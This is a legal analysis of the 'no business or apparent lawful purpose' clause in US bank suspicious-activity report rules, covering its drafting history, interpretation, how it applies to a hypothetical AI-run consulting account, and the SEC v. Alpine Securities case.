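# The "No Business or Apparent Lawful Purpose" Clause in US Suspicious-Activity Rules and AI-Run Accounts

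## The duty to report suspicious transactions and where the clause came from

In the United States, banks must report certain transactions to the Treasury even when they cannot identify a crime. One ground for a report is that a transaction has no evident purpose, or does not fit the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation for it.

Suppose a new company with one owner tells its bank that it does software consulting. Over the next five months, its balance grows from $4,000 to $900,000 through many small incoming payments. It spends almost nothing because an AI agent runs the business. Must the bank report these transactions?

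An AI-run account is held in the name of a person or company, but an AI system chooses and starts most of its transactions. An unexplained accumulation is a growing balance for which the bank can find neither a source of earnings nor a use that fits the customer, even if the owner has a good explanation.

### Suspicious activity reports

The duty to report comes from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a group of statutes dating from 1970 that require financial institutions to keep records and file reports useful against financial crime. The Secretary of the Treasury has delegated the power to write the detailed rules to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. Banks report suspicious transactions to FinCEN on a confidential form called a suspicious activity report (SAR).

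The current rule for banks is *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A bank must file a report if a transaction, or several together, total at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from illegal activity or someone is trying to hide such money, that the customer has arranged the transaction to get around BSA requirements, or that the transaction falls under 31 CFR 1020.320(a)(2)(iii). This report is about that last provision, called "the clause" from here on.

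The clause covers a transaction that "has no business or apparent lawful purpose" (the purpose limb) or is of a kind that the particular customer would not normally make (the customer limb). Under either limb, the bank must report only if it knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts (the explanation condition).

A bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may require one. If it has no suspect on that day, it can take up to 30 more days to look for one, but it must file within 60 days of detection. In urgent cases, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. The consulting company's bank knows whose account it is, so the 30-day deadline would normally apply.

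FinCEN keeps the reports in a database. According to FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996), the notice that introduced the rule, federal bank regulators, federal law enforcement agencies and, where appropriate, state agencies may use the reports. The bank keeps its supporting documents for five years and must give them to those authorities on request, without a subpoena.

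The statute forbids the bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has been reported. A bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR in a private lawsuit must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN. This secrecy is meant to stop customers from moving the money or destroying records, and to spare innocent customers an untested accusation. It covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but the bank may disclose the underlying facts, such as account records, provided that nobody involved learns of the report.

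Congress also protected banks and their employees from liability to a customer for reporting that customer or for not disclosing the report, even when the report is voluntary. As FinCEN pointed out, this does not protect the bank itself from criminal prosecution. Banks therefore have an incentive to report when in doubt, because a mistaken report carries little legal risk while a missing one may violate the BSA. The bank decides whether to keep the customer afterwards, unless an authorized official instructs it in writing.

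### Criminal referral forms

Banks were reporting suspected crimes long before the clause existed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, first put the duty into its regulations in 1971, according to a footnote in the Federal Register (2022). National banks had to report known or suspected criminal violations to the OCC, the FBI, the local US attorney and the bank's bonding company. The Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs describes the forms and procedures before 1985 as neither well established nor uniform. The Federal Reserve had referral guidelines from 1985, and the OCC adopted a regulation with a criminal referral form in 1986.

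As FinCEN described the reporting system in the Federal Register (1995), each regulator had its own form, and a bank sent copies to its regulator and to several law enforcement agencies, usually including the FBI, the Secret Service and the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service. Banks also had to report cash transactions above $10,000 on a separate form, the Currency Transaction Report, which had a box to tick if the transaction looked suspicious. Some banks used that form for suspicious transactions that involved no cash, and others telephoned a local office. Many banks that weren't sure what to do filed every form that might apply, which FinCEN found commendable. More than 10,000 banks filed over 150,000 forms a year (FinCEN, 1995), and investigators struggled to match them up.

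The referral forms were for known or suspected crimes. Banks had no obvious way to report a payment that merely made no sense, which is partly why they improvised with the tick box. The OCC's one rule about unexplained events required a national bank to report any mysterious disappearance or unexplained shortage of its own funds. In July 1995, the OCC proposed dropping that rule as redundant, since banks would still have to report a shortage if they suspected a crime (Federal Register, 1995).

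### The international wording

The clause's closest precursors are international. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G-7 countries created to fight money laundering, issued its recommendations in April 1990. One was that financial institutions should pay special attention to complex, unusually large transactions, and to unusual patterns of transactions, that had no apparent economic or visible lawful purpose. They should also look into the background and purpose of such transactions as far as they could. A separate recommendation, number 16, was that institutions should be permitted or required to tell the authorities if they suspected that funds came from crime.

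The Organization of American States (OAS) followed with model regulations on laundering drug money. International Enforcement Law Reporter's *OAS' CICAD Holds First Regional Seminar* (1993) records that experts settled the text at Punta del Este in March 1992 and the OAS General Assembly adopted it that May. Article 13 told institutions to watch for large or unusual transactions with "no apparent economic or lawful purpose". It added a category for small but periodic payments, which bears on the consulting company.

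FinCEN quoted Article 13 in a footnote to its 1995 proposal, and in 1996 it stated that its rule complied with the recommendations of both bodies. It never said that it took the clause's wording from them, but the wording makes that a fairly safe inference, and the drafting changes described below strengthen it.

The American rule goes further than the FATF text in one respect. On its face, the clause gives a bank enough grounds to report a transaction if the bank looks closely and finds no reasonable explanation. Under the FATF text, a missing purpose was a reason to look more closely, and a report depended on suspecting that the money came from crime.

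### The 1992 Act and the 1995 proposals

The Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992 authorized the Treasury to require reports of suspicious transactions "relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation", wording that affects how far the clause can reach. A 1994 Act required the Treasury to name a single agency to receive the reports. Bank regulators and law enforcement agencies had been working since 1991 on one form to replace the various referral forms, and the Treasury's project merged with theirs. The SAR came out of both projects, so it is used to report crimes as well as transactions that are merely suspicious.

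FinCEN said it relied on banks because money launderers have to use financial institutions at some point, and because the people who work there are better placed than officials to notice when a transaction lacks commercial justification. The Treasury meant to cut back routine cash reporting in exchange for this help. In its press release, it promised a shift from millions of mechanical reports to "relatively fewer, but more significant" ones.

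The OCC's draft of July 3, 1995 would have required a national bank to report suspected laundering and BSA evasion, as well as any other financial transaction it believed suspicious for any reason, whatever the amount.

FinCEN's draft of September 7 was more specific, though it also had no dollar minimum. A bank would have reported a transaction for which it knew of no reasonable explanation if any of the following applied:

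- the transaction or its details appeared to have no business purpose
- the transaction departed from the normal methods of financial commerce
- the particular customer, or that class of customer, would not normally engage in it

FinCEN seems to have known that the clause was hard to draft. It conceded that no regulation could cover every case and that one written too broadly would give banks no guidance. It asked the industry to suggest better language.

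### Objections and answers

About a third of the 33 commenters who wrote to the OCC objected to the words "for any reason". According to the OCC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures, Reports of Suspicious Activities* (1996), they argued that a catch-all with no minimum would make the proposal's dollar floors for ordinary suspected crimes meaningless, because any crime below a floor would still be a suspicious transaction. Those floors were $5,000 if the bank could identify a suspect and $25,000 if it could not. The OCC agreed and replaced the phrase, which would have left national banks with an almost unlimited duty to report, with the narrower clause and a $5,000 minimum.

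FinCEN received 30 comments, and a number of them objected to the clause itself because it required reporting transactions that nobody could definitively link to wrongdoing. FinCEN rejected this objection. It argued that laundering differs from many crimes because it consists of steps that look lawful, such as opening an account, wiring funds or investing them, and that a skillful launderer spreads these steps over several institutions so that no single one has the full picture. If that is right, a bank that had to find the crime first would often have nothing to report, since the evidence would be at other banks. Some commenters sided with FinCEN and called the standard a workable compromise. One wrote that its large bank already trained its front-line staff that way.

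FinCEN's argument explains well why a bank may miss a crime, but it does less to show how many harmless, unusual transactions banks would also report. FinCEN estimated 15,000 reports a year, each taking about an hour. That is a tenth of the number of forms previously filed each year, though duplicates had probably inflated the earlier figure.

### What changed in the final rule

FinCEN, the OCC and the Federal Reserve published their final rules on February 5, 1996. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) followed on February 16, and all four rules took effect on April 1. FinCEN kept the basic standard but changed nearly every part of the wording.

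| Part of the clause | FinCEN's proposal, September 1995 | Final rule, February 1996 | FinCEN's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | None stated for this trigger | Bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect | All three triggers should share one standard |
| Purpose | Only a business purpose mentioned | Adds an apparent lawful purpose | None given |
| Normal methods of commerce | A separate ground for reporting | No longer a ground | Gave too little guidance, and the purpose limb covered it where relevant |
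| Comparison | Particular customer or class of customer | Particular customer only | Banks might have had to compare groups by personal characteristics |
| Explanation | Bank knows of none | Bank knows of none after examining the facts | Knowing of an explanation requires an examination |
| Minimum amount | None | $5,000, adding related transactions together | Less burden, and consistency with other reporting rules |

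Two of these changes brought the text closer to the international model. The proposal had mentioned only business purpose, and the final rule added apparent lawful purpose, which both the FATF and the OAS had used. The final rule also added an instruction to look into a transaction's background and possible purpose, which closely follows the FATF recommendation.

Commenters had also questioned the phrase "reason to suspect". FinCEN kept it to build some due diligence into the system, so that a bank could not avoid the duty to report by overlooking obvious signs of suspicious activity. The rule on adding transactions together matters for an account like the consulting company's, where each receipt may be well under $5,000.

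The bank regulators described the new text more narrowly than it reads. Many commenters had been confused about how a suspicious activity differed from a suspected crime, and the Federal Reserve (1996) answered that the suspicious activity had to relate to money laundering and BSA violations. The OCC told national banks much the same, as did the FDIC's *Suspicious Activity Reports* (1996). The clause itself contains no such limit. A preamble can explain a rule without changing it, but these agencies would be examining the banks, and they evidently saw the clause as a way to catch launderers rather than a general duty to report strange behavior.

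One commenter worried that a bank would need probable cause (the standard police must meet for an arrest) before reporting a crime that depends on intent. The OCC replied that banks do not have to prove illegal conduct. They report what they suspect, and the authorities decide what to do with it.

### Easy and hard cases in 1996

FinCEN separated transactions that plainly call for a report from those that need judgment. Repeated cash deposits just under the reporting threshold are in the easy group, and so is the customer who gives false information or cancels a transaction on hearing about the reporting rules. The harder group includes:

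- payments out of proportion to the customer's stated business
- transfers that lack the usual identifying information, or seem to disguise where the money comes from or who is sending it
- repeated use of an account as a temporary resting place for money from many sources, with no clear business purpose

The consulting company partly resembles the first and last of these examples, because it takes in far more than a new one-person consultancy usually would, from many payers. But its money stays in the account, while FinCEN's resting-place example is about money that moves on. FinCEN added that what a bank knows about its customer may reasonably explain a transaction, so that it no longer counts as suspicious.

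Some bankers may not have noticed the clause at first. BankersOnline's February 1996 trade article *Suspicious Activity Rules Are Out!* told readers to file a report whenever they detected a known or suspected violation of federal law. It covered the dollar amounts, deadlines and free software, but didn't mention transactions that lack a purpose or an explanation. Staff trained according to its advice would have looked for crimes, though one article is weak evidence of what the industry understood.

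### The duty since 1996

The duty soon spread beyond banks. In the Federal Register (1997), FinCEN proposed extending it to money transmitters and to businesses that sell money orders and traveler's checks, for transactions of $500 or more. By then the FATF had revised its own recommendation to make reporting mandatory for its members instead of optional.

The 1997 notice also shows how arithmetic alone can raise suspicion. Twelve New York money transmitters were sending about $800 million a year to Colombia. To account for that total, each of the area's roughly 25,500 Colombian households would have had to send about $30,000 a year, but their average gross income was $27,000. The figures showed that legitimate transfers from these households could not explain the volume, though they did not identify a particular crime or sender. Investigators also had other evidence, including a long run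 of convictions.

Securities brokers, casinos and several other kinds of institution now file SARs under similar rules. FinCEN has delayed investment advisers' duty to file until January 1, 2028. In April 2026 it proposed new rules for anti-laundering programs, but the consultancy K2 Integrity notes that the proposal does not cover changes to SAR requirements.

The clause for banks has the same wording today as in February 1996, although its section number has changed. The $5,000 minimum is also unchanged, while consumer prices have roughly doubled. Anthony, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has urged the Treasury to raise all BSA reporting thresholds in line with inflation. This would make little difference to the consulting company, since $900,000 is far above any inflation-adjusted minimum.

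## What each part of the clause requires

Like the rule's other triggers, the clause applies only to a transaction that someone conducted or attempted "by, at, or through the bank", in the words of the eCFR, and only if the amount and the bank's state of mind meet the rule's tests. What is special to the clause comes down to a short formula:

> (purpose limb OR customer limb) AND no known reasonable explanation

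The clause doesn't mention a crime, but the rule's opening sentence repeats the 1992 Act's words about a possible violation of law, so the clause may be narrower than its own wording suggests.

### Transactions, amounts and suspicion

FinCEN defines a transaction broadly, as any purchase, sale, loan, pledge, gift, transfer, delivery "or other disposition". For a financial institution, the definition includes deposits, withdrawals, transfers between accounts and any other payment, by any means. This is the existing definition, which *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) repeats with some added words about stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar). The document is a proposal by FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, for companies that issue these tokens.

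Attempted transactions count too. If a customer asks to wire $30,000 but cancels when the bank asks questions, the bank may have to report the request even though no money moved.

Related transactions count together, so eight $700 transfers from one sender total $5,600 and exceed the $5,000 minimum. The rule doesn't set a period for adding up transactions or define which ones are related, so the bank has to look for a connection, such as a common sender or a repeated pattern. The bank may still report activity below $5,000 voluntarily. The minimum could rise. *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds for banks.

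"Knows" and "suspects" describe what people at the bank think. "Has reason to suspect" depends on what the bank should have suspected from the information it had, even if nobody there did. A bank may therefore have to report a transaction without being sure that it lacks a purpose.

The rule's grammar is slightly broken, because read literally it applies if the bank suspects that it knows of no reasonable explanation. It makes more sense to apply the suspicion only to the transaction, and to ask separately whether the bank knows of a reasonable explanation.

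### Some ordinary cases

The table applies the formula to invented customers. It covers only the clause, so a "no" in the last column doesn't rule out a report on other grounds.

| Transaction | Purpose limb | Customer limb | Known reasonable explanation | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retired teacher living on a pension receives $48,000 from abroad and won't discuss it | Probably applies | Applies | None | Yes |
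| She receives the same $48,000 and shows the bank a letter from the lawyer for her late aunt's estate | Doesn't apply | Applies | Inheritance | No |
| A trading firm sends $200,000 in a circle through four companies every month, as it has since it opened | Applies | Doesn't apply | None | Yes |
| A student who rarely spends more than $300 pays a car dealer $7,000 | Doesn't apply | Applies | Buying a car | No |
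| A stranger mistypes an account number, sends a dentist $20,000 and asks for it back the next day | Applies | Applies | A mistake | No |
| A restaurant deposits its usual $9,000 in weekly takings | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Not needed | No |
| The teacher receives a single unexplained $3,000 from abroad | Probably applies | Applies | None | No, too small |

The teacher receives the same money in the first two rows, and only the bank's knowledge differs. If she had inherited the $48,000 but the bank never found out, the bank would still have to report it.

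Inheritance is a standard example. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, mentions inheritances, gifts and real estate deals as legitimate reasons for a credit or debit that doesn't fit an account's usual activity. (The FFIEC is the council through which the federal bank regulators set common examination standards.)

The trading firm shows why the clause needs a purpose test. The firm has only ever made circular transfers, so a bank that compared new transfers only with the firm's own history would find nothing unusual.

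That comparison may not settle the customer limb. The rule refers to what "the particular customer would normally be expected" to do, which can differ from what the customer has done before. The FFIEC manual warns that monitoring based purely on past activity can mislead. Its example is a check-cashing business that regularly deposits large amounts of cash, when such a business would normally withdraw cash to pay its customers. On that approach, a transaction can be unexpected for a customer even if the customer has long made similar ones.

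FinCEN deliberately dropped "class of customer" from the final rule in 1996. A bank can still look at similar businesses, consistent with that change, if it uses them only as evidence of what this customer would probably do. For a new customer, the bank has little other evidence apart from what the customer said when opening the account.

### Whether one missing purpose is enough

"No business or apparent lawful purpose" could mean that a transaction lacks both a business purpose and an apparent lawful purpose, or that it lacks at least one of them. A $6,000 wedding present from an uncle has an obvious lawful purpose but no business purpose, so the purpose limb applies to it only on the second reading.

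Ordinary English favors reading the phrase to mean that a transaction has neither a business purpose nor an apparent lawful one, just as a person with "no brothers or sisters" has neither. If lacking either purpose were enough, family gifts, school fees and home repairs of $5,000 or more would also meet this part of the clause, because they have no business purpose. The bank would then have to exclude nearly all of them under the separate condition that it knows of no reasonable explanation.

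Reading the clause to count only lawful business purposes has some merit. If a shop deposits the takings from selling stolen phones, the deposit has a business purpose, and it seems perverse that an illegal business should keep the deposit outside the purpose part of the clause. But the bank must already report that deposit under the rule's first trigger if it suspects where the money came from, so there is no need to strain the clause's wording to cover it.

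The drafting history weakly supports the same reading. The 1995 proposal mentioned only a business purpose. If a transaction must lack both purposes, adding "apparent lawful purpose" excused ordinary household payments, which a drafter would sensibly want. If lacking either one is enough, the addition broadened the limb when commenters were already complaining about its breadth. FinCEN gave no reason for the change, so this is an inference.

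Grammatically, "apparent" modifies "lawful purpose" but not "business." A customer might therefore argue that a transaction had a real business purpose that the bank couldn't see. This argument wouldn't help much, because the bank must report if it has reason to suspect that there is no such purpose, and a purpose that doesn't show up in the bank's information can't remove that suspicion.

### Whether an explanation excuses both kinds of transaction

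The formula above has brackets, but the rule doesn't. Its structure is "A or B, and C", which someone could read in either of these ways:

- (purpose limb OR customer limb) AND no known reasonable explanation
- purpose limb OR (customer limb AND no known reasonable explanation)

The two formulas give different results for the dentist's $20,000 transfer to the wrong account. The transfer served no purpose, but it has a reasonable explanation. The bank has nothing to report under the first formula, but it must report the transfer under the second, under which no explanation can make up for the lack of a purpose.

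Lawyers who prefer the second formula could rely on a common rule of interpretation, that a qualifying phrase applies to whatever comes immediately before it. They could also argue that the condition seems to add nothing to the purpose limb, since a transaction with no purpose usually has no explanation either, whereas people often have good reasons for unusual transactions.

The text supports the first formula anyway. A comma separates the explanation condition from both limbs, which suggests that the condition applies to both. The bank must also examine the "background and possible purpose" of the transaction, a requirement that would be odd if the answer had no bearing on the purpose limb.

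The best evidence comes from a neighboring rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*, which applies to companies such as money transmitters. It has no customer limb but still has the explanation condition, attached directly to the purpose limb. FinCEN and OFAC also joined the two when they summarized their proposed stablecoin rule in 2026. FinCEN evidently thinks that a good explanation can excuse an apparently purposeless transaction.

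### Whether the explanation has to be true

Suppose there was no inheritance, and the teacher's letter is a forgery good enough to fool a careful bank officer. Did the bank break the rule by not reporting?

One could argue that it did, since a false story explains nothing, and a bank can't "know of" an explanation that doesn't exist. A policy argument is that launderers prepare stories and paperwork, so a rule that accepted any plausible story would work best against customers who hadn't prepared one.

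The rule requires a *reasonable* explanation, based on the available facts. If only true explanations counted, the word "reasonable" would be unnecessary, and a bank could break the rule through no fault of its own whenever a customer lied convincingly. Under the FFIEC manual, banks don't have to investigate or confirm the crime behind a suspicious transaction, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to guarantee that a customer's innocent explanation is true. The text therefore supports judging the explanation by what the bank could find out at the time.

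An explanation isn't enough if it contradicts the facts the bank has. If the letter names an estate in Portugal as the source but the money comes from a trading company in Hong Kong, the bank would need a reason for the difference before it could rely on the letter.

The clause is harder to apply when nobody has explained the transaction. The more natural reading is that the bank must have some fact that supports an innocent explanation over its rivals. The rule gives some support to accepting a guess, such as that a large deposit is an inheritance, because it requires the bank to consider the transaction's *possible* purpose. But if a guess were enough, almost no transaction would be reportable, because some innocent explanation fits almost any payment. The rule doesn't specify how much support is enough, and careful banks could reasonably disagree.

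### How far the bank has to look

The bank must examine "the available facts". A narrow reading limits these to the facts in the bank's own files: the account history, the application form and the details attached to the payment. This reading is predictable and suits a rule that covers every bank in the country, including very small ones. A broader reading adds whatever the bank could discover with effort, such as who owns the sender or whether an invoice is true.

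Neither extreme fits the wording well. Information on a company's website is available even if it isn't in a file, but a fact that would take an investigator weeks to establish isn't available in any ordinary sense. The FFIEC manual takes a middle position, under which staff should have access to account systems, customer records, and outside tools such as internet searches and subscription databases.

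The rule doesn't expressly require the bank to ask the customer about a payment. Asking would usually be the quickest way to get an explanation, and the secrecy provisions don't forbid it, since they prohibit revealing a report, not asking about a payment. But a bank might have good reasons not to alert someone it suspects.

A bank can't escape its duty by failing to examine the facts. Read literally, the clause applies only if the bank knows of no explanation "after examining" them, so a bank that never examines anything might claim that its duty never arose. But "has reason to suspect" was meant to stop banks from benefiting by not looking. A bank that notices the transaction but skips the examination also gains nothing, because it has no explanation to rely on.

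The examination also affects the deadline. According to the FFIEC manual, the 30 days start once the bank has carried out an appropriate review and decided that the transaction is suspicious, not when monitoring software flags it. The review should take a reasonable time, which varies with the case.

### Whether a balance can be reportable

FinCEN's definition of a transaction covers only events, such as a deposit, withdrawal, loan, pledge, transfer or delivery. A balance results from such events but isn't itself something a person can conduct or attempt.

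The argument for treating a balance as reportable is that the distinction between a balance and a transaction looks like a technicality. If nothing leaves the account, the balance is the opening balance plus the deposits. The definition of "transaction" is also deliberately loose, with phrases such as "other disposition" and "by whatever means effected". A large balance is often what gets the bank's attention, and the FFIEC manual lists reports of significant balance changes among the tools for finding unusual activity.

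Even so, the text is better read as requiring a bank to report transactions, never a balance alone. The distinction matters when the deposits have good explanations. For example, a nurse who lives with her parents might save nearly all her salary for eight years, until she has $400,000. Although most people would find this unusual, the bank would have nothing to report under the clause, because it knows where every deposit came from and why, and not spending the money isn't a transaction.

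The balance can still count as evidence, because the "background" of a new deposit includes what happened to the earlier ones. If a company says it needs customer payments to buy stock but then buys none for a year, its explanation for the payments is weaker. The bank would report the payments, partly because the balance was untouched.

For the consulting company, then, the bank has to explain the roughly $896,000 that came in, but it doesn't have to separately explain why the money stayed there.

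### How the wording differs for other institutions

FinCEN reused the clause when it extended the reporting duty, but with changes.

| Institution | Minimum | Customer limb | Mentions patterns of transactions | Trigger for facilitating crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | $5,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Broker-dealers | $5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual funds | $5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Money services businesses | $2,000, with an exception | No | Yes | Yes |
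| Stablecoin issuers (proposed) | $5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All of these rules have the purpose limb and the explanation condition. FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (2002) extended the duty to brokers and dealers in securities. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by brokers or dealers in securities of suspicious transactions* requires a broker-dealer to consider the transaction "or a pattern of transactions of which the transaction is a part". The same words appear in *Reports by mutual funds of suspicious transactions*, which applies to transactions after October 2006.

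The bank rule doesn't mention patterns of transactions. A bank could argue that FinCEN left them out deliberately, since it included them in other rules. On that reading, the bank would add small payments together to reach $5,000 but judge the purpose of each one separately. That would matter a great deal for an account that receives thousands of small payments, since a single $40 payment rarely looks suspicious.

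The argument that banks have a narrower duty is weaker than it looks. FinCEN wrote the bank rule first, so the missing words don't show that it considered and rejected them. The rule also applies to a transaction that "involves or aggregates" at least $5,000, and the natural reading is that the bank tests the purpose of that same combined transaction. In their 2026 proposal, FinCEN and OFAC described the duty to report suspicious patterns as consistent with the existing rules and named banks first among the institutions those rules cover, so FinCEN doesn't seem to think that banks' duty is narrower.

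The extra trigger applies when someone uses the institution to facilitate criminal activity. It could cover legally earned money put to criminal use, such as wages sent to pay for a crime. According to the FinCEN and OFAC notice, the bank rule lacks this trigger because it is older than the rules FinCEN has issued since 2001, all of which include it. FinCEN also doubts that the trigger adds much to the others. Even without it, banks must report many suspected crimes under their own regulators' rules, as the FFIEC manual sets out.

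Money services businesses must report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more, but the minimum is $5,000 for transactions that an issuer of money orders or traveler's checks finds by reviewing its clearance records. According to the FinCEN and OFAC notice, FinCEN chose the $2,000 minimum in 2000 because law enforcement had described serious abuse at even smaller amounts and because FinCEN wanted to cover transfers below the $3,000 level at which these businesses had to keep records. State regulation of the industry was also uneven.

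Omitting the customer limb makes sense for businesses whose customers may visit only once, though this is inferred from how those businesses work. The omission changes the result in a few cases. Suppose a woman who sends her mother $200 every month suddenly sends $6,000 to a stranger and writes "tuition" on the form. The payment has an apparent lawful purpose, so the purpose limb may not apply. A bank would still have to consider whether the payment was out of character for her. A money transmitter would have no separate duty to do so under this part of its rule, although the change might lead it to doubt the stated purpose.

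FinCEN currently regulates stablecoin issuers as money services businesses, with the $2,000 minimum and no customer limb. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 statute on stablecoins used for payments, requires the Treasury to treat permitted issuers as financial institutions under the BSA. A rule that FinCEN and OFAC proposed in April 2026 would give them the broker-dealer wording. The agencies' summary leaves out the customer limb, but the proposed regulation, which would be the binding text, includes it. The change would reduce issuers' duty by raising the minimum but extend it by adding the customer limb.

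As of October 2026, the BSA duties in this framework were unfinished. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC finalized its requirements on reserves, redemption and custody, which take effect on January 18, 2027, but left BSA duties to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury.

The proposal also limits the phrase "by, at, or through". Stablecoin holders can pay each other without dealing with the issuer, but each payment runs through the issuer's smart contract, the program that records who owns the tokens. Under the proposed rule, such a payment isn't a transaction through the issuer merely because it uses that program. FinCEN and OFAC reasoned that the issuer can see these payments but often can't tell who made them or why, and that requiring issuers to report them would produce many defensive filings of little value. They added that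 the limit shouldn't affect how anyone reads the rules for other institutions, so a bank can't use it to disregard payments that its software handles automatically.

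## What courts have said and how far the statute lets the clause reach

Courts have rarely had to interpret the clause. No reported federal decision appears to settle when a transaction lacks a business or apparent lawful purpose, or when it is out of character for a customer. The most detailed ruling on SARs, *SEC v. Alpine Securities*, concerned a broker-dealer and depended on a reporting trigger that the bank rule doesn't have. The statute may limit the clause more than any ruling has.

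### Why there are few rulings

Most enforcement cases end in a settlement, so no judge decides what the rule means. Banks need their regulators' permission to merge or expand, which gives them a reason to settle. When California Pacific Bank went to court over a Bank Secrecy Act order from the FDIC, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Ninth Circuit Rejects Challenges to a Cease-and-Desist Order Imposed by the FDIC* (2018), called it a rare challenge by a bank.

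Secrecy also limits the number of cases, because a customer normally never learns of a report and so can't argue in court that the clause didn't cover his transaction. Even when the government sues a firm over its reports, the reports stay sealed. In the Alpine case the judge replaced digits with dashes, so a deposit of between 80 and 90 million shares appears in her opinion as "8- million".

Private parties also can't sue under the BSA, because courts have held that Congress left its enforcement to the government. If a fraudster empties a pensioner's savings through an account whose activity made no sense, the pensioner can't sue the fraudster's bank under the BSA for failing to report it. She may have a state-law claim, for instance that the bank knowingly helped the fraud, but that depends on what the bank knew and did, and a court can decide it without interpreting the clause.

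That leaves institutions that refuse to settle, and Alpine was one of them.

### Alpine's business and its reports

Denise Cote, the federal district judge in New York who heard the case, set out the facts in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Alpine Securities Corporation* (2018). Alpine was a clearing broker, meaning it completed trades arranged by other brokers, kept the records and held the shares. It mostly handled penny stocks, which trade below $5 a share, and many of its trades came from an affiliate with the same owner.

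Penny stocks are well suited to a fraud called pump and dump. The organizers acquire a large block of nearly worthless shares, promote them with false claims to raise the price, and then sell them to the public. They need a broker to sell the shares on the market, so a large deposit of cheap shares followed by quick sales is a well-known warning sign.

FINRA, the body through which the brokerage industry regulates itself, examined Alpine in 2011 and 2012. It found that Alpine had filed no SARs for more than six months of 2011, and that its compliance officer had considered them optional. Alpine did file 823 SARs during the period FINRA reviewed, but they all followed one of two templates. Alpine used one template 559 times, and it recorded little more than that a customer had deposited a large number of low-priced shares. In 2014, examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)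 sampled 252 of more than 4,600 recent reports and concluded that half of those sampled left out important facts that Alpine knew.

One report described a deposit of over 27 million shares. Alpine's file held a news article about the customer's guilty plea to a conspiracy related to counterfeiting, but the report didn't mention it.

The SEC sued in June 2017. It relied on its own Rule 17a-8 because FinCEN had never given it power to enforce the BSA. The 1981 rule requires broker-dealers to follow the Treasury's BSA rules on reports and records.

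### The two 2018 opinions

Because the SEC alleged thousands of violations, Judge Cote first asked for samples. The SEC submitted 36 reports, and she used them to set the legal standards in a March 2018 opinion. She held that the SEC could sue under its own rule and didn't have to prove that Alpine had broken it knowingly or carelessly. She also found the sampled narratives incomplete, but only on the assumption that Alpine had a duty to file those reports. Alpine said it had filed many of them voluntarily, and Cote ruled that the SEC had to prove the duty.

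The SEC came back with a test for when the duty arose. Under this test Alpine had to report a large deposit of low-priced shares if its files also contained at least one of six red flags:

- litigation connected with the customer or with the company that issued the shares
- an issuer that was a shell company, or whose stock had a troubled history
- recent promotion of the stock
- an issuer that Alpine couldn't verify, for instance because its website didn't work
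- a deposit far larger than the stock's normal trading volume
- foreign involvement

For some reports without these flags, the SEC relied instead on how often Alpine had reported the same customer.

In December 2018 Cote accepted the six-flag test for these deposits and granted much of what the SEC asked for. The total came to 2,720 violations. The table's figure for incomplete narratives is that total minus the other two kinds of violation.

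| Alleged failure | Number alleged | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with incomplete narratives | 1,593 | 1,006 |
| Groups of sales that Alpine never reported | 1,242 | 1,218 |
| Reports without supporting files | 496 | 496 |
| Reports filed late | 251 | 0 |

The last row matters to any bank that files reports because an examiner expects them. FINRA had told Alpine to file those 251 reports, and the SEC offered no other evidence that the rule required them. Cote held that this wasn't enough, because a regulator's demand for a report doesn't prove a legal duty to file one.

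She didn't treat every red flag as decisive either. One issuer's chief executive had settled an SEC case in the 1990s over sales he made in 1988, and she left open whether that had any bearing on deposits in 2011 and 2012. An issuer's past as a shell company counted only if it was still one at the time of the deposit or had been within the year before. For 22 reports about one customer, the SEC argued that the customer often traded shares of dubious companies, but Cote answered that it hadn't explained why this would make all the customer's deposits suspicious.

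### Unreported sales and patterns

Alpine had reported many large deposits but not the sales that followed. In one example, a customer deposited more than 80 million shares in early February 2012, began selling about six weeks later and had sold 87% of them within fifteen days. Alpine argued that it had already reviewed each deposit assuming the customer would sell, and that reporting the sales too would flood regulators with reports. Cote replied that one SAR can cover many transactions, and that reporting a suspicious deposit doesn't excuse a firm from reporting suspicious sales.

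A bank might try to distinguish this part of the case because the broker-dealer rule expressly covers patterns of transactions and the bank rule doesn't. Cote's March opinion makes that harder by quoting FinCEN's 2002 explanation that the pattern language only made explicit a requirement that, in FinCEN's view, the bank rules already implied. This is FinCEN's opinion of its own rule rather than a holding about banks, but it is direct evidence that FinCEN expected banks to judge related payments together.

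### The penalty, the appeal and the Supreme Court

The SEC asked for $22,736,000, or $10,000 for each missing or incomplete report and $1,000 for each missing file. Alpine argued for no more than $720,000. In her September 2019 opinion on remedies, Cote (2019) ordered Alpine to pay $12 million and issued an injunction against further violations. She noted that her count of violations was conservative because it included only those Alpine could not genuinely dispute.

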